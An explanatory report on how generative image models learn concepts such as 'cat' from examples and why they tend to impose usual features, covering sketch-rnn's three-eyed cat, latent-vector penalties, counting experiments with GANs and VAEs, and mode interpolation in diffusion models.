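# How image models generalise a concept such as "cat", and why they enforce its usual features

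## What does a network learn when it learns to draw cats?

A generative image model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures and then produces new ones. The best-known kind, the text-to-image model, draws what a user describes in words. Image models draw ordinary cats well but have trouble with unusual ones. In 2017, a network that had learned from sketches of cats received a drawing of a three-eyed cat and redrew it with two eyes. Image models also make the opposite mistake, such as adding an unrequested sixth finger to a hand. Both mistakes relate to how a network generalises a concept such as "cat" from examples, and in particular how it treats a feature that nearly all the examples share.

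### Fitting a distribution to pictures

Image models are usually described in terms of probability. A probability distribution over images specifies how likely each possible image is. Among cat photographs, a tabby on a sofa is far more likely than a grid of random coloured dots. Nobody can write down the true distribution of cat photographs, but engineers have a finite sample from it, the training set. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model as a network whose adjustable parameters specify a second distribution. Training searches for parameter values that bring this distribution close to the true one. Generating a picture then means drawing a sample from the model's distribution.

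The standard measure of how close the model's distribution q is to the true distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over images x drawn from p. The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log q(x), which can be estimated from the training pictures. This method is called maximum likelihood because it selects the parameters under which the training pictures would have been most probable. Lai and colleagues point out that the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a kind of image that occurs in the data. Spreading a little probability over images that never occur increases the divergence only slightly.

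A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that training samples cover only a vanishing fraction of a space with that many dimensions. Many different distributions fit these samples about equally well, so the samples alone don't determine how the model fills the enormous gaps between them. That depends on the model's inductive bias, which is whatever in its design or training makes it generalise one way rather than another.

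The model described so far draws an arbitrary cat. Conditioning makes its output depend on an additional input, which can be a label, a sentence, or another picture. The model learns a separate distribution of images x for each input y, written q(x|y), where y might be the prompt "a black cat asleep". If a user supplies an input that matches nothing in the training set, the model will still return an image.

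By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given a prompt is proportional to the image's probability without any prompt, multiplied by the probability of the prompt given that image. Suppose that tailed cats outnumber tailless ones by 999 to 1 in the model's distribution, and that the model gives the words "without a tail" a probability 100 times higher for a tailless picture than for a tailed one. The odds still favour a tail by about ten to one. The 999 to 1 ratio is an example of a training prior, the expectation that a model has formed from the frequencies in its training data. Real image models do not do this calculation explicitly, but it shows how a model can respond to a prompt and still draw the wrong thing.

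### Four kinds of model

Research on unusual cats and extra fingers involves four designs of image model. Kingma and Welling introduced one of them, the variational autoencoder, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the latent vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that the decoder can turn a vector drawn at random from that distribution into a new image.

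A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real ones. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator, and the training never involves computing the probability of an image.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. Engineers train the network by adding noise to real pictures and having it learn to restore them. *How to use score-based diffusion in earth system science* (2025) explains this procedure with satellite images. Many systems add guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence.

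An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece in a fixed order and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predicted probabilities. Language models produce text in the same way.

The designs differ in how they measure the fit between model and data. Autoregressive models maximise the likelihood of the data, variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on it, and adversarial networks, in the ideal case, minimise a different measure of mismatch. A diffusion model learns which small changes would make a noisy image more probable. All of them learn about cats from a finite set of examples, so they all face the problem of the gaps between those examples.

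### Three things called generalisation

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for at least three achievements, and a model can manage one of them while failing at another.

The most modest form of generalisation is to produce new images of a familiar kind, such as a tabby that appears in no training photograph but could have. Even this needs explaining, because a sufficiently powerful diffusion model that optimised its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, as *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, split success into novelty, meaning that the outputs are not copies, and fidelity, meaning that they match the true distribution. A model could achieve novelty without fidelity by producing pure noise, or high fidelity without novelty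 by copying its training pictures.

Marion and Wu trained diffusion models on between 2,048 and 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to see when the models start copying. With larger training sets, copying started later and the models reached a higher peak fidelity before then. Earlier work had found that the time until copying starts grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so training on a very large set normally ends long before that point. Marion and Wu therefore regard the question of why large models do not copy as mostly settled. They regard it as an open question what the models learn before copying would start, which is the question relevant to drawing cats.

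An experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) partly shows what an image model learns. Two diffusion models were each trained on 2,048 photographs of celebrity faces, with none in common. Once the models began to memorise these photographs, their images grew steadily less alike, and each model's images moved towards its own training set. This suggests that before then, both models had learned regularities of faces in general, such as having two eyes.

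A harder task is compositional generalisation, which means combining known features that never occurred together in training. A model trained on green parrots and grey cats, but no green cats, generalises compositionally if it draws a green cat on request. The hardest case is a feature value that never appeared in training, such as three eyes on a head when every head in the training set had one or two.

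The distinction between these last two cases depends on how the network encodes a picture. If it encodes an eye as a part that can sit at many positions, then a third eye on the forehead is a new combination of a familiar part and a familiar place. If it encodes something closer to "number of eyes", then three is outside the range in its training pictures. One cannot tell from those pictures which encoding a network has learned, which is one reason good drawings of ordinary cats are weak evidence of how well it can draw unusual ones.

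### What a cat must have and what cats usually have

A necessary condition for being a cat is a feature that every cat must have. A usual feature is one that appears in nearly all the training examples, such as the tail in pictures of cats. A variant is a member of the concept in which a usual feature is missing or altered.

Real cats that lack a usual feature are easy to find. Sphynx cats have almost no fur. Manx cats, a breed from the Isle of Man, carry mutations in a gene called *TBXT*, and according to *Congenital and Breed-Associated Vertebral Anomalies in Dogs and Cats* the effect ranges from a moderately shortened tail to no tail at all. But a Manx need not be tailless. *Genetic epidemiology of blood type, disease and trait variants*, a survey of more than 11,000 domestic cats, found one of three tested short-tail mutations in only 9 of 30 Manx cats, and breeders keep long-tailed Manx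 in their programmes.

Injury and illness produce other variants. *Complications and owner satisfaction associated with limb amputation in cats* (Wagner, DeSandre-Robinson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 59 amputations from 2007 to 2017. Vets also remove eyes, and *Current Therapeutics and Future Perspectives to Ocular Melanocytic Neoplasms* lists blindness with pain among the reasons. The animal is still a cat after either operation. A tail, fur, four legs and two eyes are usual features of cats, but none of them is necessary.

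Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether everyday concepts have necessary conditions that anyone could list. On the classical view, a concept is a definition made up of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Classical Theory of Concepts*). The stock example is "bachelor", an unmarried man. Convincing definitions of this kind have proved rare, and Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in 1953 that the things one word covers may share only a family resemblance, meaning overlapping similarities with no feature common to all. According to the prototype view, which builds on this idea, a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties, so some members are more typical than others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the idea on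 six broad categories, such as fruit and furniture. In their study, 400 students listed the attributes of 20 members of each category. In four categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two there was none. The more attributes a member shared with the rest, the more typical other people had rated it, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

Rosch and Mervis found many more attributes shared by all members in narrow categories such as "chair" and "car" than in broad ones such as "furniture". "Cat" is probably closer to the narrow kind, so a collection of cat pictures will have many features that almost all the cats share.

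Rosch and Mervis also noticed an error in people that resembles the networks' error. Their subjects felt sure that the members of a broad category had many attributes in common, even when they could not name one that held up against counterexamples. This is probably because people think of typical members. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2, so somebody who thinks of cars and buses on hearing "vehicle" will see common features that sleds and elevators lack. A training set of mostly typical cats could mislead a network in a similar way, although this comparison concerns only the examples and does not show that people and networks make the error through the same process.

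People can judge what an animal is by something other than its looks. Asked about a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most adults and even children answer that it is still a dog, which is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as a difficulty for the prototype view. An image model can use only looks and whatever the captions add.

### Why examples alone cannot settle the matter

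Suppose a training set holds 10,000 drawings of cats, all with two eyes. If two eyes are required, the probability of this is 1. If two eyes are merely common, and one cat in 100,000 has some other number, the probability is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.90. The drawings therefore provide little evidence for choosing between these two possibilities. They are strong evidence against an exception rate of one in a hundred, and they make any rate above roughly one in 3,300 implausible, but no finite number of drawings can distinguish a rate of zero from one that is small enough.

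More data would not close the gap entirely, because a feature can be universal among cats without being required. Even if every cat that ever lived had kept both its eyes, a cat that lost one tomorrow would still be a cat. To learn this from pictures, a network needs either a picture of a one-eyed animal labelled "cat" or help from elsewhere, such as pictures of one-eyed dogs together with an inductive bias that makes it apply what it learns about dogs to cats.

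Maximum likelihood slightly favours the strict rule that cats always have two eyes, because when the training set contains no exceptions, the best-fitting rate of exceptions is exactly zero. But a model that reserves one thousandth of its probability for cats with some other number of eyes loses only about 0.001 in average log-likelihood per drawing. Two networks can therefore reach almost the same training score even if one treats two eyes as fixed and the other allows exceptions. Which one training produces depends mostly on inductive bias, which only experiments can reveal.

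A model that responds to the prompt "a cat" by drawing one with two eyes and a tail has made no mistake. This report uses "enforcement" for the error a model makes when the input or the prompt specifies something different and the model draws the usual feature anyway, as when a user asks for a tailless Manx and gets one with a tail.

Violation is the opposite error, in which a model breaks a regularity that held throughout its training data although the prompt didn't call for it. A familiar example is a sixth finger on an ordinary hand. The weak penalty allows this error too, because a model that draws one such hand in a thousand loses very little likelihood. A single picture can contain both errors, such as an unwanted tail on a Manx cat and a sixth finger on its owner's hand.

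## Why did a cat-drawing network turn three eyes into two?

Sketch-rnn, a neural network from Google Brain, redrew a three-eyed cat with two eyes. In *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, Ha and Eck (2017) trained a version of it on people's quick doodles of cats and then gave it new doodles to redraw. It redrew ordinary cats as similar ordinary cats.

Nobody had programmed the network with the number of eyes a cat has. It must have left out the third eye because of the drawings it learned from, its design and the way Ha and Eck trained it.

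### The drawings

The drawings came from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game that gives players less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. Ha and Eck selected 75 kinds of object. For each kind, they used 70,000 drawings for training, 2,500 to check progress during training and 2,500 for the final test. The network that redrew the three-eyed cat had learned only from cat drawings.

The game's rules affected what these drawings contain. Kaiyrbekov and Sezgin (2019), in *Stroke-based sketched symbol reconstruction and segmentation*, labelled the parts of 500 drawings in each of five categories, including cats. They had to choose the drawings carefully because a vast number in the collection had parts missing. Players ran out of time, and most stopped as soon as the game's recognition software guessed the object. Someone in a hurry may leave out a cat's body or legs but has little reason to add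 a third eye. The training set therefore probably contains many cats with too few parts and hardly any with too many, although Ha and Eck do not report how many eyes the cats have.

Sketch-rnn represents a drawing as a list of pen movements rather than pixels. Each movement consists of five numbers (Δx, Δy, p1, p2, p3). The first two give the horizontal and vertical distance from the previous point. One of the other three is always 1 and the rest are 0. If p1 is 1, the pen draws a line to the next point. If p2 is 1, the pen lifts after this point, and if p3 is 1, the drawing is finished. Ha and Eck simplified the lines so that each drawing had fewer than 200 points. An eye is a short, unlabelled run of movements, and a third eye is one more run. Since the format can record three eyes as easily as two, the third eye must be lost later.

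### From a drawing to a latent vector and back

Sketch-rnn is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder has two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a running summary at each step. One processes the pen movements from first to last, and the other from last to first. Another layer converts their two final summaries into 128 means (μ) and 128 standard deviations (σ).

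The latent vector z is then a random draw based on these numbers:

z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is noise sampled afresh from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the same drawing gives a slightly different vector each time. Ha (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Draw*, an article for Google's research blog, explains that the noise is added to prevent the network from reproducing its input exactly, so that it has to capture the essence of the drawing.

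The decoder is another recurrent network. At each step it receives z and the previous pen movement and outputs a probability distribution for the next one. This distribution combines 20 bell-shaped distributions for the direction and distance with three probabilities for the state of the pen. The program picks a movement at random from the distribution, feeds it back into the decoder and repeats until the drawing ends. The decoder has access only to z and a running summary of its own strokes so far, not to the original drawing.

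A setting called temperature, written τ and usually between 0 and 1, controls how random these picks are. At τ = 1, the program samples from the decoder's distribution unchanged. Lower values exaggerate the differences between options. If one option is twice as likely as another at τ = 1, it is four times as likely at τ = 0.5 and about a thousand times as likely at τ = 0.1. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely movement.

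### The two parts of the loss

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise a single number, the loss:

Loss = L_R + w_KL L_KL

The reconstruction loss L_R measures how improbable the decoder finds the real drawing, given the drawing's latent vector. It is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the true pen movements, divided by a fixed maximum length. Lower values are better. They can be negative because pen positions are continuous, so the decoder gives them probability densities, which, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

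The second term, L_KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for z and the standard bell curve. For each of the 128 numbers in the vector it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

and L_KL is the average over all 128. The expression is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. In that case the number is pure noise and carries no information about the drawing. Recording any detail of a drawing means moving μ away from 0 or σ away from 1, and the loss goes up by an amount that depends on the weight w_KL. A detail is worth recording only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs.

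Ha and Eck used w_KL = 1.00 unless they stated otherwise. They phased in the penalty during training and gave no reward for reducing L_KL below 0.20. Their results for cats were as follows.

| Setting | L_R | L_KL |
|---|---|---|
| w_KL = 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.29 |
| w_KL = 0.50 | −1.33 | 0.70 |
| w_KL = 0.25 | −1.46 | 1.01 |
| Decoder alone | −0.57 | none |

The conference version of the paper, Ha and Eck (2018), gives the same figures. The last row is for a decoder trained without an encoder. It shows how well a network can predict the strokes of a cat drawing when it has learned how people draw cats in general but has no information about this particular cat. Adding a latent vector improves the prediction, and the improvement is larger when the penalty is weak.

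L_KL also limits how much information the latent vector z can carry about a drawing. Multiplying L_KL by 128 and converting the result to bits gives an upper bound on the average amount. This bound is about 54 bits at the standard setting, w_KL = 1.00, and about 187 bits at w_KL = 0.25. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so at the standard setting the decoder receives on average at most the equivalent of about 54 such answers. The drawing may have well over a hundred pen movements, and the decoder has to supply everything else from what it has learned about cats.

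### Four odd inputs

Ha and Eck report that when sketch-rnn redrew ordinary cats, the results were similar to the originals, but even these occasionally gained or lost a detail, such as a whisker, a mouth or a nose. The three-eyed cat was one of several inputs they chose for being unlike the training drawings.

They also gave the cat network a drawing of a toothbrush. It returned a cat-like figure with long whiskers, in the same orientation as the toothbrush. Ha offers this as evidence that the network doesn't just look up the closest normal cat in a memorised collection. The argument is plausible, since few people would draw a cat shaped like a toothbrush, but comparing the output with the most similar of the 70,000 drawings would have been a stronger test.

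A second network, trained only on drawings of pigs, was given a drawing of one with eight legs. Ha's article says the network drew a similar pig with four legs, but the paper reports that the redrawn pigs generally had two to four. Some also had stray marks on the body or a pair of eyes that was not in the original. Ha and Eck suggest that the decoder may have been imitating the number of strokes in the input. If so, the latent vector still carried some trace of the four extra legs, but the decoder did not draw it as legs. The same network redrew a truck as a pig that looked a bit like a truck.

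Ha concludes from the three-eyed cat that the model "has learned that cats usually only have two eyes", a modest claim about frequency. Ha and Eck went further in the conclusion of their 2017 paper, where they described the model as able to correct features that it "deems to be incorrect". The 2018 conclusion no longer contains that sentence. Quartz's *Google took your drawings and taught its AI to sketch* made the stronger claim that the network knows the parts of a cat and corrects human mistakes. But a three-eyed cat need not be a mistake, and the network cannot distinguish a slip of the pen from a deliberate third eye. It also could not reject the toothbrush, because a network that has learned only from cats will turn any input into something like a cat.

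### Where the third eye can get lost

Ha and Eck did not trace the third eye through the network. The eye could have disappeared at several points in the design, but the account below is inference, and nobody has measured how much each point contributed.

The encoder may fail to record the third eye. In training, it learns to record differences that help to predict the training drawings. Some cats have a body and others are only a head, so recording this difference reduces the loss. Ha's examples suggest that the latent vectors capture such differences. In the pig network, they control the size and position of the nose and whether the pig has a body and legs. If no training drawing has a third eye, recording one never reduced the loss. The extra strokes will still change the encoder's output somewhat, because every stroke affects its running summary. But the decoder was never trained to turn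 that change into an eye, and may produce a longer whisker or a busier drawing instead. The stray marks on the eight-legged pig fit this explanation.

Suppose instead that the encoder records the third eye by shifting one of the 128 numbers. Let that number have a mean of 0 for two-eyed cats and 3 for three-eyed cats, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The decoder is then about 90 times more likely to receive a value of 3 from a three-eyed cat than from a two-eyed one. But the noise can easily push the number down to 2, where the ratio is only about 4.5, or just as easily up to 4, where it is about 1,800. A more reliable signal would need a larger gap between the means or less noise, and L_KL penalises both.

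The decoder then has to combine an uncertain signal with what it has learned about cats in general. Bayes' rule shows how much this prior knowledge matters. Suppose that the signal favours three eyes by 100 to 1, and that 1 in 10,000 training drawings has three eyes, or seven out of 70,000. The odds of three eyes are 1 to 9,999 before the signal and 100 to 9,999 after it, so the probability is about 1%. If instead 1 in 10 training drawings had three eyes, the same signal would change the odds from 1 to 9 into 100 to 9, and the probability would be about 92%.

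These numbers are invented, but the calculation is relevant to sketch-rnn because L_R is lowest when the decoder's probabilities match the frequencies of the drawings that could have produced a given z. A decoder that drew three eyes every time it received the 100 to 1 signal would be wrong 99% of the time in the first example. A well-trained decoder should redraw the rare cat with two eyes if it is trained only to predict drawings like those in the training set.

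If the training set has no three-eyed cats, the prior odds in this calculation are zero, and a real network's behaviour depends on its inductive bias.

The decoder's own earlier strokes may add to the effect. In the training drawings, two eyes were usually followed by a nose, a mouth or whiskers. Ha and Eck showed how strongly earlier strokes influence later ones by giving the outline of a face to a decoder that had no encoder, and so no latent vector to guide it. The decoder added eyes, a nose and hair in sensible positions.

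At a low temperature, a decoder can give a variant such as a third eye some probability and still almost never draw it. If drawing the eye were a single choice with a probability of 1%, setting τ to 0.5 would reduce this to about 1 in 10,000. The calculation is only a rough guide, because an eye consists of several pen movements.

### What happens when the design changes

Ha and Eck ran one experiment relevant to this explanation, although it did not use the three-eyed cat. They trained networks on crabs, faces, pigs and rabbits together, with different values of w_KL. The inputs were hybrids: a rabbit with a pig's mouth and tail, a person with animal ears, and a rabbit with crab claws. With w_KL = 1.00, the network left out the pig features, the animal ears and the claws. With w_KL = 0.25, its drawings tended to keep the features of both classes but were less coherent.

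This is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the latent vector helps enforce the usual features. It can't show whether odd features disappear because the encoder doesn't record them or because the noise obscures them, since w_KL affects both. The hybrids also differ from the three-eyed cat in that claws and pig tails were common in the training set, though not on people or rabbits, so the decoder was well trained to draw them. A lower w_KL might be less effective at preserving a third eye, which the decoder was never trained to draw.

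Ha and Eck propose making use of this behaviour by setting a high w_KL and a low temperature to turn a crude sketch into a more attractive one. The same settings that clean up a shaky line would probably also remove a third eye drawn on purpose.

*Sketch-pix2seq* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2017) compared networks with and without the penalty, L_KL, using both sketch-rnn's encoder and one that takes the drawing as an image. With the penalty, sketch-rnn trained on cats, pigs and rabbits sometimes returned a rabbit or a cat when given a pig. So the penalty can make a network change the kind of animal as well as remove an unusual feature. Without it, the latent vectors for different kinds of drawing formed separate clusters. The 59 people who judged the results also took more of the drawings for human work when the penalty was absent: 53% against 50% with sketch-rnn's encoder, and 60% against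 57% with the image encoder.

Removing the penalty did not end enforcement, however. Chen and colleagues gave their picture-reading network cartoon characters, including Pikachu, a creature with long ears. The network had been trained on only a few kinds of animal and vehicle, and it redrew Pikachu as a rabbit with ears at the same angle and a similar smile. Without the penalty, the encoder can pass on far more detail, but the decoder can still draw only in terms of what it has learned.

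Kaiyrbekov and Sezgin kept the penalty and the noise, but their network, stroke-rnn, encodes and redraws each stroke separately, so a drawing with ten strokes gets ten latent vectors instead of one. Versions trained on only one class could redraw objects of other classes well, especially those made of common arcs, lines and circles. A stroke-rnn trained on cats doesn't have to encode how many circles the whole drawing contains, because it receives each one separately. It would probably keep a third eye, although Kaiyrbekov and Sezgin did not test this.

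Their examples suggest that the model was now enforcing the usual shapes of individual strokes. Most versions had trouble with the unusual stroke that forms an airplane's fuselage, and the one trained on flowers produced a hybrid of petals and fuselage. One five-petalled flower also lost a petal as the temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, so more randomness does not necessarily preserve an unusual feature.

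Later work has measured the loss of detail. *Generating Sketches in a Hierarchical Auto-Regressive Process for Flexible Sketch Drawing Manipulation* (2025) reports that SketchEdit, which also gives each stroke its own code, passes about ten times as much information from the input to its generator as networks that use a single code for the whole drawing. *Linking Sketch Patches by Learning Synonymous Proximity for Graphic Sketch Representation* (2022) reports that, on one of three datasets, about 93% of the redrawings by a network called RPCL-pix2seq were recognisable as the right class. It also tests whether each redrawing, when encoded again, can be used to find its original in the test set. On the strictest version of this search, only about 18% led to the right drawing. A network can therefore reliably preserve the class of a drawing but lose much of what distinguishes it from others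 in that class. These scores cover ordinary drawings, so they don't directly measure what happens to extra eyes.

### Enforcement or ordinary forgetting?

The evidence for the three-eyed cat is thin. Ha and Eck show a handful of inputs that they chose themselves. They do not report how often a three-eyed cat kept all its eyes, or whether it would have done so at a lower w_KL. Magenta, a Google project on machine learning in art and music, later put a demo online in which anyone could have a drawing redrawn, for instance by giving a cat to a crab network. This made it easy to try more odd inputs, but casual use of the demo does not establish how often the networks fail.

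The third eye may also have been just another lost detail, since sketch-rnn sometimes drops a mouth or a nose from an ordinary cat. *Sketch-Inspector* (Pang, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes the original network as forgetting features that human drawings contain. To test whether the network forgets eyes or is pulled towards drawing two, one could have it redraw many cats with one, two and three eyes and count the eyes in the results. A pull towards two eyes would turn three into two much more often than two into one, and would sometimes give a one-eyed cat a second eye. Simple forgetting would only remove eyes. The extra pair of eyes on the eight-legged pig and the missing crab claws at high w_KL make simple forgetting less convincing as the whole explanation, but the count is still needed.

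Sketch-Inspector illustrates how an attempt to improve quality can strengthen the usual features. Pang and colleagues added a second network to a sketch-rnn already trained to draw cats. The second network receives a picture of the unfinished drawing and adjusts the position of the next stroke. They noticed that the combined system tended to put eyes on cats' faces where sketch-rnn had left them out. They then trained a third network, rather than asking people, to tell the two systems' cats from human drawings. It classified 13.6% of the combined system's cats as human drawings, against 7.4% for sketch-rnn alone. Pang and colleagues state that this is an increase of 46%, but it is 84%.

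The new cats were also more alike, and Pang and colleagues call the original sketch-rnn more creative. They count the added eyes as an improvement, which is reasonable when the user hasn't asked for anything unusual. Adding eyes would be enforcement if the user wanted a cat without them, but Pang and colleagues did not test this case.

### Any outline becomes a cat

Another network from 2017 shows that what a model enforces depends on how it receives its input. *Image-to-Image Demo* (Hesse, 2017) was an online program that turned line drawings into cat photographs. It used pix2pix, a generative adversarial network that learns from pairs of pictures. Hesse used software to extract the edges from about 2,000 stock photographs of cats, and the network learned to produce each photograph from its edges.

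Users could draw anything, and the network filled it with the colours and textures of a cat. AI Weirdness' *Fun with a neural net that transforms line drawings to cats* describes a scribble that became a furry cat with a fluffy underbelly, and a drawing of a rooster that became a bright-eyed cat with a furry crest on its head. Hesse found the same effect with other objects. A network trained on handbags turned a drawing of a shoe into a very oddly textured shoe.

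Sketch-rnn would have had to compress the rooster into 128 noisy numbers, and might well have turned its crest into a pair of ears. Hesse's network kept the crest and covered it with fur, probably because the user's lines determined the shape at each place in the picture and the network only had to fill in what lay between them. Little in that task would change the number of parts. Hesse's favourite result was a "cat-beholder", named after a many-eyed monster from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Ha notes that earlier adversarial networks sometimes drew cats with three or more eyes even without such a prompt.

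Another reason the eyes were a weak point of the demo is that, as Hesse reports, the edge-finding software often missed them. The network therefore trained on many pairs in which the photograph had eyes and the line drawing had none, and it could reproduce those photographs only by adding eyes that were missing from the drawing. This may partly explain what Hesse calls "nightmare faces", although he did not test it by retraining the network with better edges.

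## Does a network learn a rule that cats have two eyes?

Earlier image generators drew cats with three or more eyes. Ha and Eck cite these cats, along with dogs with several heads, as examples of how hard it was for generators that work with pixels to produce a coherent whole. Such cats do not fit the explanation that sketch-rnn redrew the three-eyed cat with two eyes because it had learned a rule about cats.

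A network that had learned a strict rule that cats have two eyes would never draw a third unprompted. A network might instead learn only a tendency to draw two, because its training pictures had two, and could then sometimes draw a different number. Researchers can test this by training a network on pictures that all contain the same number of some feature, letting it generate pictures freely and counting that feature in each one.

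### Training on a number that never changes

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) ran this test on generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*. In some training sets, each picture showed the same number of coloured dots in random places. In others, each picture showed the same number of simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, in the style of CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes. The sets held between 100,000 and a million pictures, so the networks had ample evidence of the number. Three people counted the objects in the pictures the networks generated.

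Networks trained only on pictures of three objects typically drew between two and five. Those trained on six dots drew between four and nine. The networks drew the training number most often, and they drew too many slightly more often than too few. Zhao and colleagues point out that monkeys make a similar pattern of errors when judging numbers.

They call the spread of results around a single training value the model's impulse response, a signal-processing term for a filter's output when it receives one sharp pulse. The spread is wider for some features than for others. In another experiment, every training picture showed a circle with the same share of red, for instance 30%. The networks produced circles whose shares of red formed a bell curve around that value, but they reproduced the circle's size and position much more precisely.

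The dots in the experiment could be anywhere, but a cat's eyes are in roughly the same two places on every face. A network that is precise about position could reliably draw two eyes by putting one in each place, without encoding the number two. The results with dots may therefore overstate how often a network would draw the wrong number of eyes.

The impulse response also predicts what happens when the training pictures have several different values. If p(k) is the share of training pictures with value k, and r_k(z) is the probability of producing z after training on k alone, then the probability of producing z is approximately

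q(z) ≈ Σ p(k) r_k(z).

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a convolution, the operation by which a filter blurs a signal. When they trained a network on circles that were 30% or 90% red, the amounts of red in the circles it generated formed two separate bell curves, as a convolution predicts.

The formula fails when the values are close together. After training on circles with 30% or 40% red, the networks were most likely to produce circles with 35%, which no training picture had. People make a similar error. After studying a set of similar examples, participants in psychological experiments are more likely to accept the set's average, which they have never seen, as a member than they are to accept the examples themselves. If networks treat cats in the same way, they may blend slightly short tails with tails of the usual length but keep taillessness as a separate possibility, because it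 is different enough.

### When a network keeps a pairing and when it drops it

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether networks keep to the combinations of features in their training pictures. Their pictures of circles had about 2,000 possible combinations of size, position and share of red, and each training set contained between 10 and 400 of these. When trained on about 20 combinations, the networks generated almost exactly that set. When trained on about 80, they also generated many new ones. The same happened with pictures of three handwritten digits. Enlarging the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of pictures.

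In tests on CLEVR scenes with two objects, the network kept to a regularity without exceptions in one training set but not in another. In a training set with 16 combinations of shapes and colours, a torus and a cone appeared together only as a blue torus and a red cone, and the network almost always kept to these colours. In a set with 81 combinations, a cone and a cylinder appeared together in only two colour schemes, but the network drew them in all the colours almost equally often. It drew the pair about as often as it had appeared in training, so it had learned how common the pair was but not the restriction on its colours.

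A regularity can therefore hold in every training picture and still have little influence on the output, depending on how much the pictures vary in other ways. Zhao and colleagues consider this a drawback because some objects come only in certain colours, and they give the example that swans are not black. But Australia has black swans, so a network that drew one after training only on white swans would not be making a mistake.

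These experiments used small networks of two older kinds. Most of the research on extra fingers since then has concerned diffusion models.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t sets the proportions of picture and noise in x_t. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps, often 1,000, so x_t changes from an almost clean picture into almost pure noise. The network receives x_t and the step number t, and learns to produce an estimate of the noise, written ε_θ.

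Estimating the noise amounts to learning the score function. Let p_t(x) be the probability density of noisy pictures at step t. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

s_t(x) = ∇ log p_t(x)

For each pixel, the score gives the rate at which the log probability rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Together, these rates give the direction of change that makes the picture more probable fastest. The network's estimate of the score is −ε_θ / √(1 − ᾱ_t). Because of the minus sign, the direction towards more probable pictures is the one that removes noise.

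To generate a picture, the program repeats this denoising step:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε_θ) + √(1 − α_t) z

Here α_t is ᾱ_t divided by ᾱ_{t−1}, and z is fresh noise. Each step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, rescales the picture and adds a little of this fresh noise. At any step, the program can also estimate the finished picture by putting the noise estimate into the mixing equation and solving for x₀.

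The network is trained to minimise the squared error of its noise estimate, so its best estimate of the finished picture is an average over the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. At the start of generation, this average is a blur. As the noise decreases, fewer clean pictures remain plausible, and details such as the position of an eye become definite.

### Results that fall between the training pictures

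Trouble can arise when the plausible pictures form separate groups. Suppose that a "picture" is a single number and that the training set contains only the values 1 and 2, equally often. For a noisy value x, the best estimate of the clean value is

1.5 + 0.5 tanh(0.5 (x − 1.5)/σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. (The calculation ignores the shrinking factor √ᾱ_t.) With σ = 0.5, the estimate for x = 1.48 is 1.48 and the estimate for x = 1.52 is 1.52. With σ = 0.05, they are about 1.00 and 2.00. Near the end of the process, then, the correct estimate has to jump from one value to the other as x crosses a very narrow gap.

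Neural networks tend to learn smoother curves than this. If a network returns 1.4 inside the gap, the number can get stuck there, and the program then outputs a value that never occurred in training. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, call this mode interpolation. A mode is a region where the training data are concentrated, and interpolation means filling in between such regions.

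They first demonstrated the effect with single numbers. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and then generated 100 million more. A small share fell between the clusters, where the true probability is practically zero. This share shrank with more training data or more denoising steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer results fell between it and the cluster at 2. When they replaced the learned score with the true one, the in-between values disappeared, which is strong evidence that the error lies in the network's estimate of the score and not in the sampling procedure.

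Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 25 clusters of points arranged in a square grid. It produced extra points between neighbouring clusters but not between distant ones. To check whether this depended on the grid's alignment with the axes, they rotated the grid by 45 degrees and got the same result.

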